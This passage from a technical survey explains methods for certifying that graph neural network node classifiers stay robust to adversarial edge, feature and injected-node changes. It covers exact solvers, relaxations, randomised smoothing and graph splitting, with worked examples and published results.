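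GNNev handles GraphSAGE-type networks, which take a plain sum, maximum or mean over the neighbours, but not the GCN, which weights neighbours by degree. It also treats attributes as real numbers that may move within a range, so its results are not comparable with those for the twelve-word budget. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska ran GNNev on 1,000 random nodes from each of two fraud-detection graphs, Amazon and Yelp, with up to 300 seconds per node. With mean aggregation, changing a single attribute flipped up to 75.8% of the predictions. On the Amazon graph, letting the username length, which a fraudster can choose, vary between 1 and 10 flipped 29.1% of the nodes.

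Another approach falls between the fast bounds and the exact solver. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) represents sets of possible values as polynomial zonotopes. These shapes can be curved and non-convex, so they preserve more of the dependence between hidden numbers than straight lines do. The method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of uncertain features and edges. It allows features and edges to vary together, which is harder than varying features alone. A changed edge alters the weights in Â, which multiply the hidden numbers, so the problem is no longer linear even without the ReLU.

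## How can one prove that no allowed edge change flips a node?

Edge changes are harder to certify than word changes because they alter both the weights in Â and the hidden values those weights multiply. Adding one edge to a paper also rescales the weights of its existing edges.

As a result, the effects of separate edge changes don't add up, even in a network without the ReLU. In the chain a – b – c – d, inserting a – d raised the surrogate loss for a from −0.62 to +0.33, and inserting a – c raised it to −0.04. Adding both gains to −0.62 gives +0.91, but the loss with both edges in place is +0.48. The sorting rule, which gives exact answers for words in a linear network, depends on such sums, so it doesn't carry over to edges.

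### Bounding a product

Suppose an averaging weight w lies between 0 and 0.4 and a hidden number h lies between 0 and 2. A linear program can't contain the product wh, but it can contain a new unknown p that stands for it. Since w, 0.4 − w, h and 2 − h are never negative, multiplying either of the first two by either of the last two never gives a negative number. Multiplying out the four combinations and writing p for wh gives four linear inequalities:

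p ≥ 0,  p ≥ 0.4h + 2w − 0.8,  p ≤ 0.4h,  p ≤ 2w

At w = 0.2 and h = 1, the true product is 0.2, but the inequalities allow any value from 0 to 0.4. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, here 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.2, so halving either range halves this maximum. As with the triangle around the ReLU, the relaxed problem includes every real case, so its minimum is a safe lower bound on the margin. But a GCN contains many such products, and their errors accumulate.

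### Averaging by random walk

Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid these products by certifying a different graph network, π-PPNP, which processes features and averages over the graph in separate steps. A small neural network first scores each node for every class from the node's own words. Personalised PageRank, a variant of Google's measure for ranking web pages, then averages the scores. It uses a random walk that starts at the target t. At each step, the walker follows a random outgoing link with probability α and otherwise jumps back to t. The weight of node u's scores in t's final scores is the share of time the walker spends at u. The small network does not use the edges, so an attacker who changes edges can only change the walk.

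Take a rival class c and the reference class y, and let r(u) be node u's score for c minus its score for y. The attacker wants the walker to visit nodes where r is high, so r acts as a reward for each visit. The expected reward that a walker at u collects before the next jump is

x(u) = r(u) + α · (mean of x over the nodes that u links to)

and the target's margin against c is −(1 − α) · x(t).

This is a Markov decision process, a model in which someone repeatedly chooses actions that steer a random process and collects rewards. The attacker's action at each node is the choice of its outgoing links. With only a local budget b_v on each node's outgoing links, an algorithm called policy iteration finds the worst graph exactly:

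1. Solve the equations above for x on the current graph.
2. Compute the gain from each link that the attacker may change. Adding a link from i to j gains x(j) minus the current mean at i, and deleting one gains the mean minus x(j).
3. Start again from the clean graph and, at each node v, make up to b_v changes with the largest positive gains.
4. Stop if the graph is the same as in the previous round. Otherwise return to step 1.

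In the earlier chain, let each link now run in both directions, and let the rewards be the old score differences of −1 for a and b, +1 for c and +3 for d. Each paper may add one link to another paper and can't drop any. With α = 0.6, the values of x are −1.51 for a, −0.85 for b, 2.01 for c and 4.20 for d. Paper a links only to b, so a link to d gains 4.20 + 0.85 = 5.05 and a link to c gains 2.86. The attacker therefore links a to d, and b to d for the same reason. No new link would raise x for c or d. In the next round, x(a) is 0.5 and the best links are unchanged, so the algorithm stops. The margin of a has fallen from 0.60 to −0.20, so its prediction flips.

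| Probability α of following a link | Margin of a, no attack | Worst-case margin of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.12 | −0.70 |

An attacker has less influence when the random walk jumps back to its starting node more often. On real graphs, Bojchevski and Günnemann found that lowering α, which makes these jumps more frequent, certified significantly more nodes and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

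The worst graph doesn't depend on where the walker starts. In the example, the links a → d and b → d are also the worst case for b. One run per ordered pair of classes therefore covers every node in the graph, so Cora-ML needs at most 49 runs. With 10,000 changeable links, the algorithm finishes in a few rounds, which take a few seconds in total. The worst-case margins are exact, so a negative margin comes with a working attack and no node remains undecided.

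### A shared budget makes the problem hard

Local budgets alone allow an attacker to change every node. With one change per node on Cora-ML, the attacker could make up to 2,995 changes to flip the prediction for a single paper. A global budget B on the total number of changes is more realistic, but the attacker must then choose which nodes to change, and the best choice depends on the target.

Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this version is NP-hard because it contains link building, the older problem of choosing which k pages should link to a given page to raise its PageRank the most. The proof also rules out any algorithm that can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in time polynomial in the graph's size and the required precision.

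They therefore compute only a bound. They write the problem as a linear program with extra products that count the changed links, then replace the products with inequalities like the four above. Most of these inequalities are redundant, and a single constraint remains. Under it, changing a link at node i counts as p/P of a change, where p measures how often the walker visits i and P is the highest value of p that the local budgets allow. If p is 2% and P is 8%, each change counts as a quarter, so a budget of 5 could allow 20 such changes. The relaxation gives the attacker more power than the real budget does, so the certificate remains valid but some nodes are left undecided.

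In the experiments, the local budget was b_v = max(d_v − 11 + s, 0), where d_v is the number of outgoing links and s the attack strength. At s = 6, the attacker can't change any links of a node that has five or fewer. This protects most nodes in Cora-ML, where the average is about 2.8. At s = 10, the attacker may change all but one of a node's links. The attacker also couldn't remove the edges of a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that keeps the graph connected. These make up about a third of all edges in Cora-ML. The reported shares of certified nodes are therefore optimistic for nodes with few links.

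Nodes were much easier to certify when the attacker could only delete edges than when edges could also be added. The PageRank network was more robust than label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores the words. Nodes whose two-hop neighbours mostly shared their class had the largest worst-case margins, as they did under feature changes. On Citeseer, training on the worst-case margins raised the share of certified nodes by around 13% at s = 10, the strength used in training. It also raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss.

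The user decides which links the attacker can't change, so the certificate can also help choose which links to protect. This is called adversarial immunisation. In the chain with α = 0.6, suppose a platform can lock the outgoing links of one paper. Locking a's links leaves a with a worst-case margin of +0.36, which certifies it, but locking b's links leaves a's margin at −0.09, so the attack still works. On a large graph there are far too many combinations of links to try, and one lock can help several nodes, so the best set is hard to find.

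### Deletions in a GCN

A standard GCN averages, applies the ReLU and averages again, so the PageRank method doesn't apply. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, published the first certificate for this network under edge changes. It covers only edge deletions, the weaker attack, but it can also be used to protect against insertions. They assume that an attacker may already have inserted up to q edges per node and Q in total. Deleting those edges would restore the clean graph, so if no allowed deletion changes the prediction, the insertions didn't change it either.

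Under this reading, the guarantee holds for a network with given weights, so it doesn't cover the harm that false edges do during training. It also doesn't cover edges that an attacker deleted, or edges inserted after the check.

The first difficulty is that the entries of Â, 1/√(d_u d_v), are not a convex function of the edges. Zügner and Günnemann treat the entries as the unknowns and work out the values they can take. Suppose two linked papers have normalised degrees of 5 and 3, which gives a weight of 0.258. If each paper may lose one link, the weight is 0 if the link between them is removed and at most 1/√(4·2) = 0.354 otherwise. The method lets the weight take any value from 0 to 0.354, and it adds limits on each row and on the whole matrix so that the weights can't all be extreme at once.

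The second difficulty is the products of these weights with the hidden numbers. The four inequalities give loose bounds here, so Zügner and Günnemann rewrite the problem as a jointly constrained bilinear program. Its objective is a sum of products of two groups of unknowns, and some constraints involve both groups. They solve it by branch and bound:

1. Solve a linear program that gives a lower bound on the minimum, and evaluate the true products at its solution, which gives an upper bound.
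2. If the lower bound is above zero, certify the node. If the upper bound is below zero, stop and leave it undecided.
3. Otherwise split the range of one unknown in two and bound both halves. The lower bound for the whole problem is the smaller of the two.

Halving a range halves the largest error of its product, so the bounds tighten with each split. Finding the exact minimum could take infinitely many steps, but the certificate depends only on its sign. On Cora-ML, about 80% of runs finished within 50 steps. A negative upper bound doesn't prove that a node is vulnerable because the relaxed weights may not belong to any real graph.

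According to Zügner and Günnemann, branch and bound certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. They also found that changing a single edge could alter the predicted class of up to 11% of nodes, which agrees with the single-deletion test by Dai and colleagues on Cora.

Adversarial training did not seem to increase the share of certified nodes. The only robust training method that helped consistently was the 2019 training for feature certificates, although it does not involve edge changes.

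### Turning every edge into a switch

One way to get exact answers for edge changes is to treat each changeable edge as a switch that is either 0 or 1. The four inequalities then lose their slack. If w is a switch and h lies between 0 and 2, they read

p ≥ 0,  p ≥ h + 2w − 2,  p ≤ h,  p ≤ 2w

and force p to be 0 when w = 0 and h when w = 1. A second switch for each ReLU records whether it is on. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers for such programs branch on the switches and use linear programs for bounds along the way.

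This encoding suits networks that sum the vectors of each node's neighbours, such as GraphSAGE with sum aggregation, because changing one edge doesn't affect the weights on the others. GCNs fit less easily because they divide by node degrees, which change when edges do.

The solver works better when the ranges for the network's hidden values are narrow. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) narrows them using the graph and the attacker's budget. Suppose a node sums its five neighbours' values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker may delete two links. Ignoring the budget, the sum could be anywhere from 0 to 15. But at least three values must remain, so the sum is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. When the solver considers cases where the link carrying the 5 is already deleted, one deletion is left and the range shrinks to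 between 6 and 10.

They tested a two-layer network on every node of Cora and Citeseer, allowing up to ten edge deletions in total and five per node. Every check finished, taking 0.10 seconds on average on Cora and 0.07 on Citeseer. On Cora, 82% of the nodes were robust, and on Citeseer, 88% were. The narrower ranges didn't speed up these easy cases, but they made the solver about three times faster for classifying whole graphs, such as molecules.

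Those shares are higher than a full certificate would give because, to save time, Hojny and colleagues compared the predicted class with only one rival class, the next one in the list. A node can pass this test and still flip to one of the other classes.

### Adding one layer at a time

GNNev, the tool by Liu and colleagues that first encodes only the last layer, also handles edge changes. Mean aggregation partly brings back the normalisation problem, because each deletion or insertion changes the number the sum is divided by. GNNev therefore computes the range for each way of splitting the budget between deletions and insertions, and takes the widest limits.

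The table shows results for three-layer networks with sum aggregation, again against one rival class and with deletions only.

| | 1 deletion | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, robust nodes | 93.9% | 88.8% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Citeseer, robust nodes | 95.4% | 93.0% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Cora, seconds per node | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Citeseer, seconds per node | 6.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

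GNNev decided every node on Cora and all but at most 17 on Citeseer within 300 seconds each. The shares hardly change when more than five deletions are allowed, probably because most nodes have few links to delete. On Cora, the tool by Hojny and colleagues took about 14 seconds per node on the same networks.

Liu and colleagues also tested edge changes on the Amazon and Yelp fraud graphs, which have 11,944 and 45,954 nodes. The test nodes had at most 200 nodes within three hops, so the results don't show how well the tool works on large neighbourhoods. On Cora, Citeseer and Amazon, networks with mean aggregation were clearly less robust to deletions than the others. Three or fewer changes were enough to flip most of the nodes that an attack could flip.

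For insertions, the tests allowed only one randomly chosen new link into each node, while an attacker on Cora could choose from about 7.3 million directed links. Liu and colleagues say that a practical limitation is that computation grows with the number of changeable edges. An exact answer for insertions therefore covers only the short list of links that the user supplies.

### Fast partial checks instead of a solver

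Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general-purpose solver with simple checks that may return "unknown". Their tool, RobLight, starts by marking every changeable edge as undecided and then searches as follows:

1. Run the network on the graph in which every undecided edge keeps its original state. If the prediction has changed, the search has found an attack.
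2. Compute ranges for all hidden numbers that hold whatever happens to the undecided edges. If the predicted class wins even in the worst case, no attack exists in this branch.
3. Otherwise choose an undecided edge, preferably close to the target, and search both options. Changing the edge uses up one unit of the budget.

Once the search has decided every edge, the first check gives a definite answer, so the search always finishes with one. In the worst case, the number of graphs it visits doubles with each additional edge. In practice it visits far fewer. For the Cora cases in one test, the average growth rate corresponded to about 70 steps for 20 deletable edges, compared with about two million in the worst case.

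RobLight is fast partly because it multiplies by the layer's weights first and bounds the sum afterwards. Suppose a neighbour's hidden vector is (2, 2) and the next layer subtracts the second number from the first. The neighbour then contributes exactly 0 whether or not the link exists. Bounding the two numbers separately would ignore that they appear or disappear together, and would give a range of −2 to 2. This ordering doesn't work for maximum aggregation, which RobLight handles most slowly. The tool also stores the results for parts of the graph that a change doesn't affect.

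Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks against all rival classes, with 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions for each node and a limit of 300 seconds per case. The table gives the share of cases decided and, in brackets, the average time for those cases.

| Graph | Aggregation | RobLight | GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Sum | 99.9% (0.22 s) | 75.0% (23.3 s) |
| | Maximum | 99.8% (0.36 s) | 65.5% (93.6 s) |
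| | Mean | 100% (0.11 s) | 69.0% (24.0 s) |
| Citeseer | Sum | 99.8% (0.13 s) | 93.3% (15.2 s) |
| | Maximum | 99.7% (0.26 s) | 83.2% (71.4 s) |
| | Mean | 99.9% (0.09 s) | 88.4% (13.9 s) |

In the same tests, 84% of the cases with sum aggregation on Cora were robust against one rival class, but only 63% were robust against all of them.

RobLight can also find the exact radius, the largest number of deletions that a node survives. With sum aggregation and 600 seconds per node, the results were:

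| Fewest deletions that flip the node | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 4 or more | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| No number is enough | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Not decided in time | 0.6% | 0.8% |

More than half of the nodes keep their class no matter which links the attacker deletes. But a single deletion flips about a fifth of the nodes on Cora, roughly twice the highest share that Zügner and Günnemann found for GCNs. The networks differ in both depth and how they combine neighbours, so we can't attribute the gap to either difference alone.

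Even an exact method can give a wrong answer if its software has a bug. Hojny and colleagues found that Gurobi, a commercial solver, had returned "infeasible" for several problems to which the open-source solver SCIP had found solutions. In GNNev's encoding, "infeasible" means that no attack exists, so such an error would produce a false certificate. Gurobi's developers have since fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues point out that solvers of this type, unlike RobLight, can produce a record that a separate program can check.

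### Which graphs a proof covers, and which questions have no algorithm

Renumbering a graph's nodes can change much of its adjacency matrix without changing the graph itself. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, prove that if a network's output doesn't depend on the numbering, a certificate for B edge changes also holds for every renumbered version of the graphs those changes can produce. They also extend existing certificates to attack budgets that weight edge insertions and deletions differently. This suits social networks, where adding a friend is harder than removing one.

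All these methods check a finite list of graphs, so a program with enough time could try each one. But Lu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, even for a fixed network and very simple edge changes.

When a question covers infinitely many graphs, there may be no algorithm that can always answer it. For networks that classify whole graphs, Sälzer and Lange (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no algorithm can always decide whether some graph, of any size, makes a given network produce an output with a given property. They also proved that, for node classification, an algorithm can decide robustness if no node in the input graphs has more than a fixed number of links. Such a limit also restricts how much of the graph a node's prediction can depend on. If no node has more than four links, for example, a two-layer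 network that doesn't divide by degrees can draw on at most 17 nodes, however large the graph is.

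## Can a guarantee cover any graph network, whatever its architecture?

Each certificate described so far depends on how one kind of network computes its output, so a new design often needs a new proof. Randomised smoothing uses only a network's predictions, so it works for any design. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of the graph and returns the most frequent prediction. The guarantee applies to this combined classifier rather than to the original network.

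### A vote over noisy copies

In each random copy of the graph, every pair of nodes has a 0.2 probability of being flipped, which adds an edge if the pair has none and deletes the edge otherwise. Suppose the network has a 90% chance of assigning the target paper to "neural networks" on a random copy.

An attacker now adds one edge and the defender makes noisy copies of the altered graph. The noise can turn either graph into any other, so the same copies can occur as before, and the network gives the same answer on each. Only their probabilities change. For pairs that the attacker left alone, the noise acts identically on both graphs, so only the flipped pairs matter. They sort the copies into groups by likelihood ratio, which is a copy's probability under the clean graph divided by its probability under the altered one:

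| Attacker's flips | Flipped pairs that match the clean graph | Probability, clean graph | Probability, altered graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

Nobody knows which copies make up the 90%, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which they include the copies that lose the most probability. After one flip, the 80% that match the clean graph shrink to 20%. The other 10 points come from the group whose probability quadruples, so they grow to 40%. At least 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 of the vote remains, which is more than half, so the node is certified against one flip.

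After two flips, the first 64 points shrink to 4, while the other 26, from the middle group, do not change. The guaranteed probability is only 0.30, so the node has no certificate for two flips. It would need a majority of about 0.97 to have one, compared with 0.875 for one flip.

Requiring more than half is cautious when there are many classes, because a class can win with less. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) also bounds the runner-up's share. Suppose the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the six other classes of Cora-ML, so each has 1.7%. At worst, all of a rival's copies lie in the group that grows sixteenfold, so two flips raise its share to 27%. "Neural networks" keeps at least 30% and still wins.

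### How sure the majority is

Computing the exact share of votes would require classifying every possible graph, so the defender estimates it from a sample. If 90 of 100 copies vote for the class, the defender can use a standard confidence interval (Clopper-Pearson) to conclude with 99% confidence only that the true share is at least 0.81, which is too low to certify even one flip. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the lower limit is 0.893, and the share is still at least 0.57 after one flip.

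The certificate is therefore probabilistic. At 99% confidence, the chance of issuing a false certificate for a given node is at most 1%. Raising the confidence level requires more copies or gives smaller radii, although the difference was negligible at high levels in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

They also proved that their bound is tight. For any number of flips beyond the certified radius, some classifier with the same vote shares would lose its majority or end in a tie. In the worked example, such a classifier would decide based only on the pairs that the attacker flips. A GCN is unlikely to behave like this, so its real radius may be larger, but proving a larger radius requires information about the network that smoothing doesn't use.

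### Why equal flipping fails on sparse graphs

Citation graphs have far more unlinked pairs of papers than edges. On Cora-ML, flipping 1% of the 3.9 million pairs at random deletes about 80 of the 8,000 edges and adds about 39,000, so each paper gains about 28 random links. At the 20% used in the worked example, each paper would gain about 560.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the attacker change only the target's own links, so only those need noise. They left each possible link between the target and another node unchanged with probability 0.7. On Cora, this still adds about 810 random links to a paper with four genuine ones. They tested a smoothed GCN on 100 papers, using 50,000 noisy copies for each. Its certified accuracy, the share of nodes both classified correctly and certified at a given budget, was 55% at 5 changed edges, 50% at 10 and 49% at 15. An ordinary GCN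 classifies about 80% of Cora's papers correctly.

Less noise gave better accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the attacker's budget grew. At a flip probability of 0.5, certified accuracy didn't fall at all, because the copies contain no information about the real edges. The network then relies entirely on the papers' words, so an attacker who can only change edges can't affect it.

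*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023), which applies smoothing to networks that learn node vectors without labels, reports the same difficulty. Noise that adds and deletes edges with equal probability reached at most 27% robust accuracy on Cora and 42% on PubMed. Noise that only deletes edges did significantly better.

### Separate rates for adding and deleting edges

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses two noise rates, a probability p₊ of adding a missing edge and a probability p₋ of deleting an existing one. The proof again sorts the copies into groups by likelihood ratio. If the attacker may add r_a edges and delete r_d, there are only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is. With other ways of grouping the copies, the number of groups grows with the graph's size, and the calculation becomes infeasible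 even for small graphs.

The case p₊ = 0, where the noise only deletes, can be worked out by hand. Let p be the share of copies that vote for the winning class. The guaranteed share is then

after r deletions: 1 − (1 − p)/p₋^r  after r additions: p · p₋^r

With p = 0.90 and p₋ = 0.8, this gives:

| Edges changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share after deletions | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
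| Guaranteed share after additions | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The node is certified against seven deletions but only two additions. If the attacker deletes an edge, every noisy copy of the altered graph could also have come from the clean graph, because the noise removes that edge 80% of the time. If the attacker adds an edge, 20% of the copies contain it. The clean graph never produces such copies, so its vote gives no information about them, and the proof has to count them all as wrong. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than three additions at this noise level. Certifying more requires noise that also adds edges, which brings back the clutter.

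Bojchevski and colleagues tested GCNs on Cora-ML and PubMed, training them on noisy copies so that they could cope with the noise. The method also works for word changes, where they measured the largest certified radius for a GCN, averaged over all nodes:

| Noise on the words | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flipping, 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Add 1%, delete 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Add 1%, delete 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
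| Add 0%, delete 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The choice of noise level changed the accuracy on clean data by at most 2%. With a million copies, certifying every test node of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

Edges were harder to certify than words, and added edges were the hardest. A graph attention network was more robust to word changes than a GCN or APPNP, a network that averages by personalised PageRank, but APPNP was the most robust to edge changes. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of these models is really robust, especially to edge changes. They suggest using the larger radii for deletions against edges that an attacker has already added, as Zügner and Günnemann did for GCNs.

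The same method can certify changes to edges and words together. For this test, the noise deleted 40% of the edges and added only about 80 on Cora-ML. The certificates were slightly weaker than those for one type of change alone.

### Counting the messages that arrive

Smoothing gives pessimistic guarantees partly because it ignores how messages travel through a graph network. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses this information and still covers any network that passes messages along edges. It assumes an attacker who controls a few nodes after training and can set all of their features to any values. Rewriting a single Cora-ML paper in this way could take 2,879 word changes, far beyond the radii in the table above.

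The noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides all of a node's features with probability p_a, replacing them with a learned placeholder. An altered node can influence a copy only if its features are visible and at least one path to the target survives. For one of their settings on Cora-ML, p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, a direct neighbour's message arrives with probability

0.206 × 0.69 = 0.14

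and the message of a node two steps away, with a single path to the target, arrives with probability

0.206 × 0.69² = 0.10

In the worst case, the attacker controls the vote on every copy in which a message from an altered node reaches the target. If Δ is the probability that at least one such message arrives, the top class loses at most Δ of the vote and a rival gains at most Δ. If the top class has 90% of the vote and a rival has 10%, the target's prediction is certified as long as Δ is below 0.40. Δ is 0.37 for three direct neighbours and 0.34 for four nodes two steps away, so the prediction is certified against either group.

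Once Δ reaches 0.5, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a node. If the noise only hides features, with p_a = 0.85, four altered nodes give Δ = 0.48 and five give 0.56, so the radius cannot exceed four. However, the method needs few copies. In this setting, about 2,000 were enough for Cora-ML and took 17 seconds.

The smoothed attention networks kept about 79% to 80% accuracy on Cora-ML. These figures come from networks with an extra connection that always passes on the target's own features, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who alters the target itself. Removing about 8% of the edges before the vote left fewer paths to intercept, which made the certificates considerably stronger, and accuracy stayed at 80%. This assumes the attacker acts after the edges are removed.

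The method doesn't certify inserted edges, since an attacker who can add edges can open any number of new paths to the target.

### Certificates against injected nodes

A certificate for added edges can in principle cover fake nodes, because a fake node without links affects no other node, and each link it has counts toward the edge budget. If the noise deletes each edge with 80% probability, a fake node with five links loses all of them in only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the noisy copies. A class predicted in 90% of the copies before the attack is then guaranteed only 0.9 × 0.33 = 29% after it.

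*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) adds a second kind of noise that cuts off whole nodes. If this noise isolates each node with probability 0.9, the fake node is harmless in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 93% of the copies, and the guaranteed share is 0.84. The certificate then covers up to eight fake nodes with five links each. Under the same budgets, the method had much higher certified accuracy than sparsity-aware smoothing adapted to injected nodes.

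The noise also cuts off the target's genuine neighbours nine times out of ten, so the network has to classify mostly from the target's own features. A network that ignores the graph is unaffected by nodes injected after training, so a certified accuracy is only impressive if it exceeds that network's ordinary accuracy.

### Cleaning up the noisy copies

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, try to recover the accuracy lost to the noise. Before the network classifies a noisy copy, an augmenter removes links between papers with dissimilar words and adds links between papers with similar ones. The number of links it removes and adds depends on the noise level. The guarantee still holds because smoothing works for any classifier, and the augmenter becomes part of the classifier.

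The most successful augmenter, SimAug, learns from the training graph which words help predict whether two papers are linked. It scores every pair of papers once and reuses the scores for all copies of the graph. On Cora-ML, the whole procedure took 9 minutes, slightly less than without SimAug, because the cleaned copies have fewer edges.

The table compares smoothed GCNs with and without SimAug. Lai and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training and classified 10,000 noisy copies of each graph. The noise deletes 80% of the edges when certifying against deletions. When certifying against additions, it deletes 60% of the edges and links 20% of the unlinked pairs. The columns with a budget show certified accuracy.

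| Attacker may | Graph | SimAug | No attack | 5 edges | 10 edges | 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete edges | Cora-ML | No | 78.1% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 48.8% |
| | | Yes | 79.3% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 61.4% |
| | Citeseer | No | 70.0% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| | | Yes | 73.8% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 60.8% |
| | PubMed | No | 78.8% | 71.2% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| | | Yes | 80.0% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 66.2% |
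| Add edges | Cora-ML | No | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| | | Yes | 75.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| | Citeseer | No | 14.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| | | Yes | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| | PubMed | No | out of memory | – | – | – |
| | | Yes | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 437% in clean accuracy on Cora-ML is relative to the 14.0% in the table. Random guessing among seven classes would do as well, and the network probably gives every node the same class. The gains for deletions, 7.5 to 12.6 points at 20 edges, better reflect what SimAug contributes.

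The constant 70.9% and 80.0% for additions suggest that the edges hardly matter to these classifiers. SimAug rebuilds much of the graph from the papers' words, which the attacker can't change here. On Cora-ML, 92% of the links in the cleaned copies join papers of the same class, compared with 85% in the original graph. As with node isolation, the fair comparison is with a network that uses only the words, but Lai and colleagues' certified results don't include one.

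AuditVotes also has a filter that discards copies on which the network's confidence is low, so only the rest vote. A small counterexample disproves Lai and colleagues' theorem that any filter preserves the guarantee if one simply computes the vote shares from the remaining copies.

Suppose the noise flips each pair with probability 0.2, and the network answers A when a certain pair is unlinked and B when it is linked. The filter keeps all the unlinked copies and half of the linked ones. The clean graph lacks the link, so the filter keeps 80% of the copies with answer A and 10% with answer B. A therefore has 89% of the remaining votes, and according to the theorem it should still have at least 56% after one flip. But if the attacker adds the link, the filter keeps 20% of the copies with answer A and 40% with answer B, so the prediction changes to B.

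The proof fails because it uses the probability of each group of copies before filtering, and the filter changes these probabilities. A valid version would keep the discarded copies in the total when computing the shares. The table therefore gives results without the filter. The filter raised the reported certified accuracy on Cora-ML from 61.4% to 66.7% at 20 deletions and made almost no difference for additions.

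### Splitting the graph instead of sampling it

The vote can also use fixed parts of the graph instead of random copies. A defender divides the graph so that each change affects only one part, classifies the target node in every part, and counts the votes. The resulting guarantee has no sampling error.

Suppose there are 50 parts, and 32 vote for "neural networks", 15 for "theory" and 3 for other classes. Each changed edge can at worst turn one vote for "neural networks" into a vote for "theory". After eight such changes, the result is 24 to 23 and the prediction is unchanged. A ninth would make it 23 to 24, so the certified radius is eight.

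GNNCert, a method published in 2024, divides a graph's edges into parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of an edge's two endpoints into a number. Each part contains all the nodes and their features but only its own edges. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one part, because the other edges keep the same hashes.

To cover feature changes as well, GNNCert also divides the nodes into groups and shows the features of only one group at a time. Using 10 groups of edges and 5 groups of nodes gives 50 combinations. A changed edge now affects 5 votes, and a node with changed features affects 10. The same result of 32 to 15 would hold after one changed edge, but not after a change to one node's features, so covering both kinds of change makes the guarantee much weaker.

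According to *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025), GNNCert only classifies whole graphs. Lai and colleagues adapted the edge split to individual nodes and, using 20 parts, compared it with smoothing on Cora-ML. The table shows certified accuracy, which for smoothing covers deletions only.

| Method | No attack | 3 edges | 5 edges | 7 edges | 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 65.1% | 5.7% |
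| Split with SimAug | 77.0% | 76.6% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 6.9% |
| Smoothing | 78.1% | 71.3% | 65.1% | 59.6% | 54.9% |
| Smoothing with SimAug | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 66.0% |

Splitting gives stronger guarantees than smoothing against five or seven edge changes, and its guarantees cover added edges as well as deleted ones. It classified the nodes in 0.02 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for smoothing. But it has a hard limit, because ten changes can turn a unanimous vote of 20 parts into a tie.

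Accuracy stays steady under the split because the words alone decide the vote for most papers. Each of the 20 parts has about 400 edges for 2,810 papers, so in any one part most papers have no links. A paper with six links has neighbours in at most six parts. In the other fourteen or more, the network has only the paper's words to use, so it gives the same answer each time. The words alone decide the vote for every paper with fewer than ten links, which includes most papers in Cora-ML. Their certificates therefore mainly confirm that a classifier that hardly uses the edges is hard to attack through them.

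### Fake nodes with any number of links

When the graph is split by edges, a fake node with many links can change many votes. In the 50-part example, one fake node with nine links would be enough to flip the prediction. AGNNCert, by Li and Wang, covers any combination of changes to edges, nodes and features, and offers a second way to split the graph that avoids this weakness.

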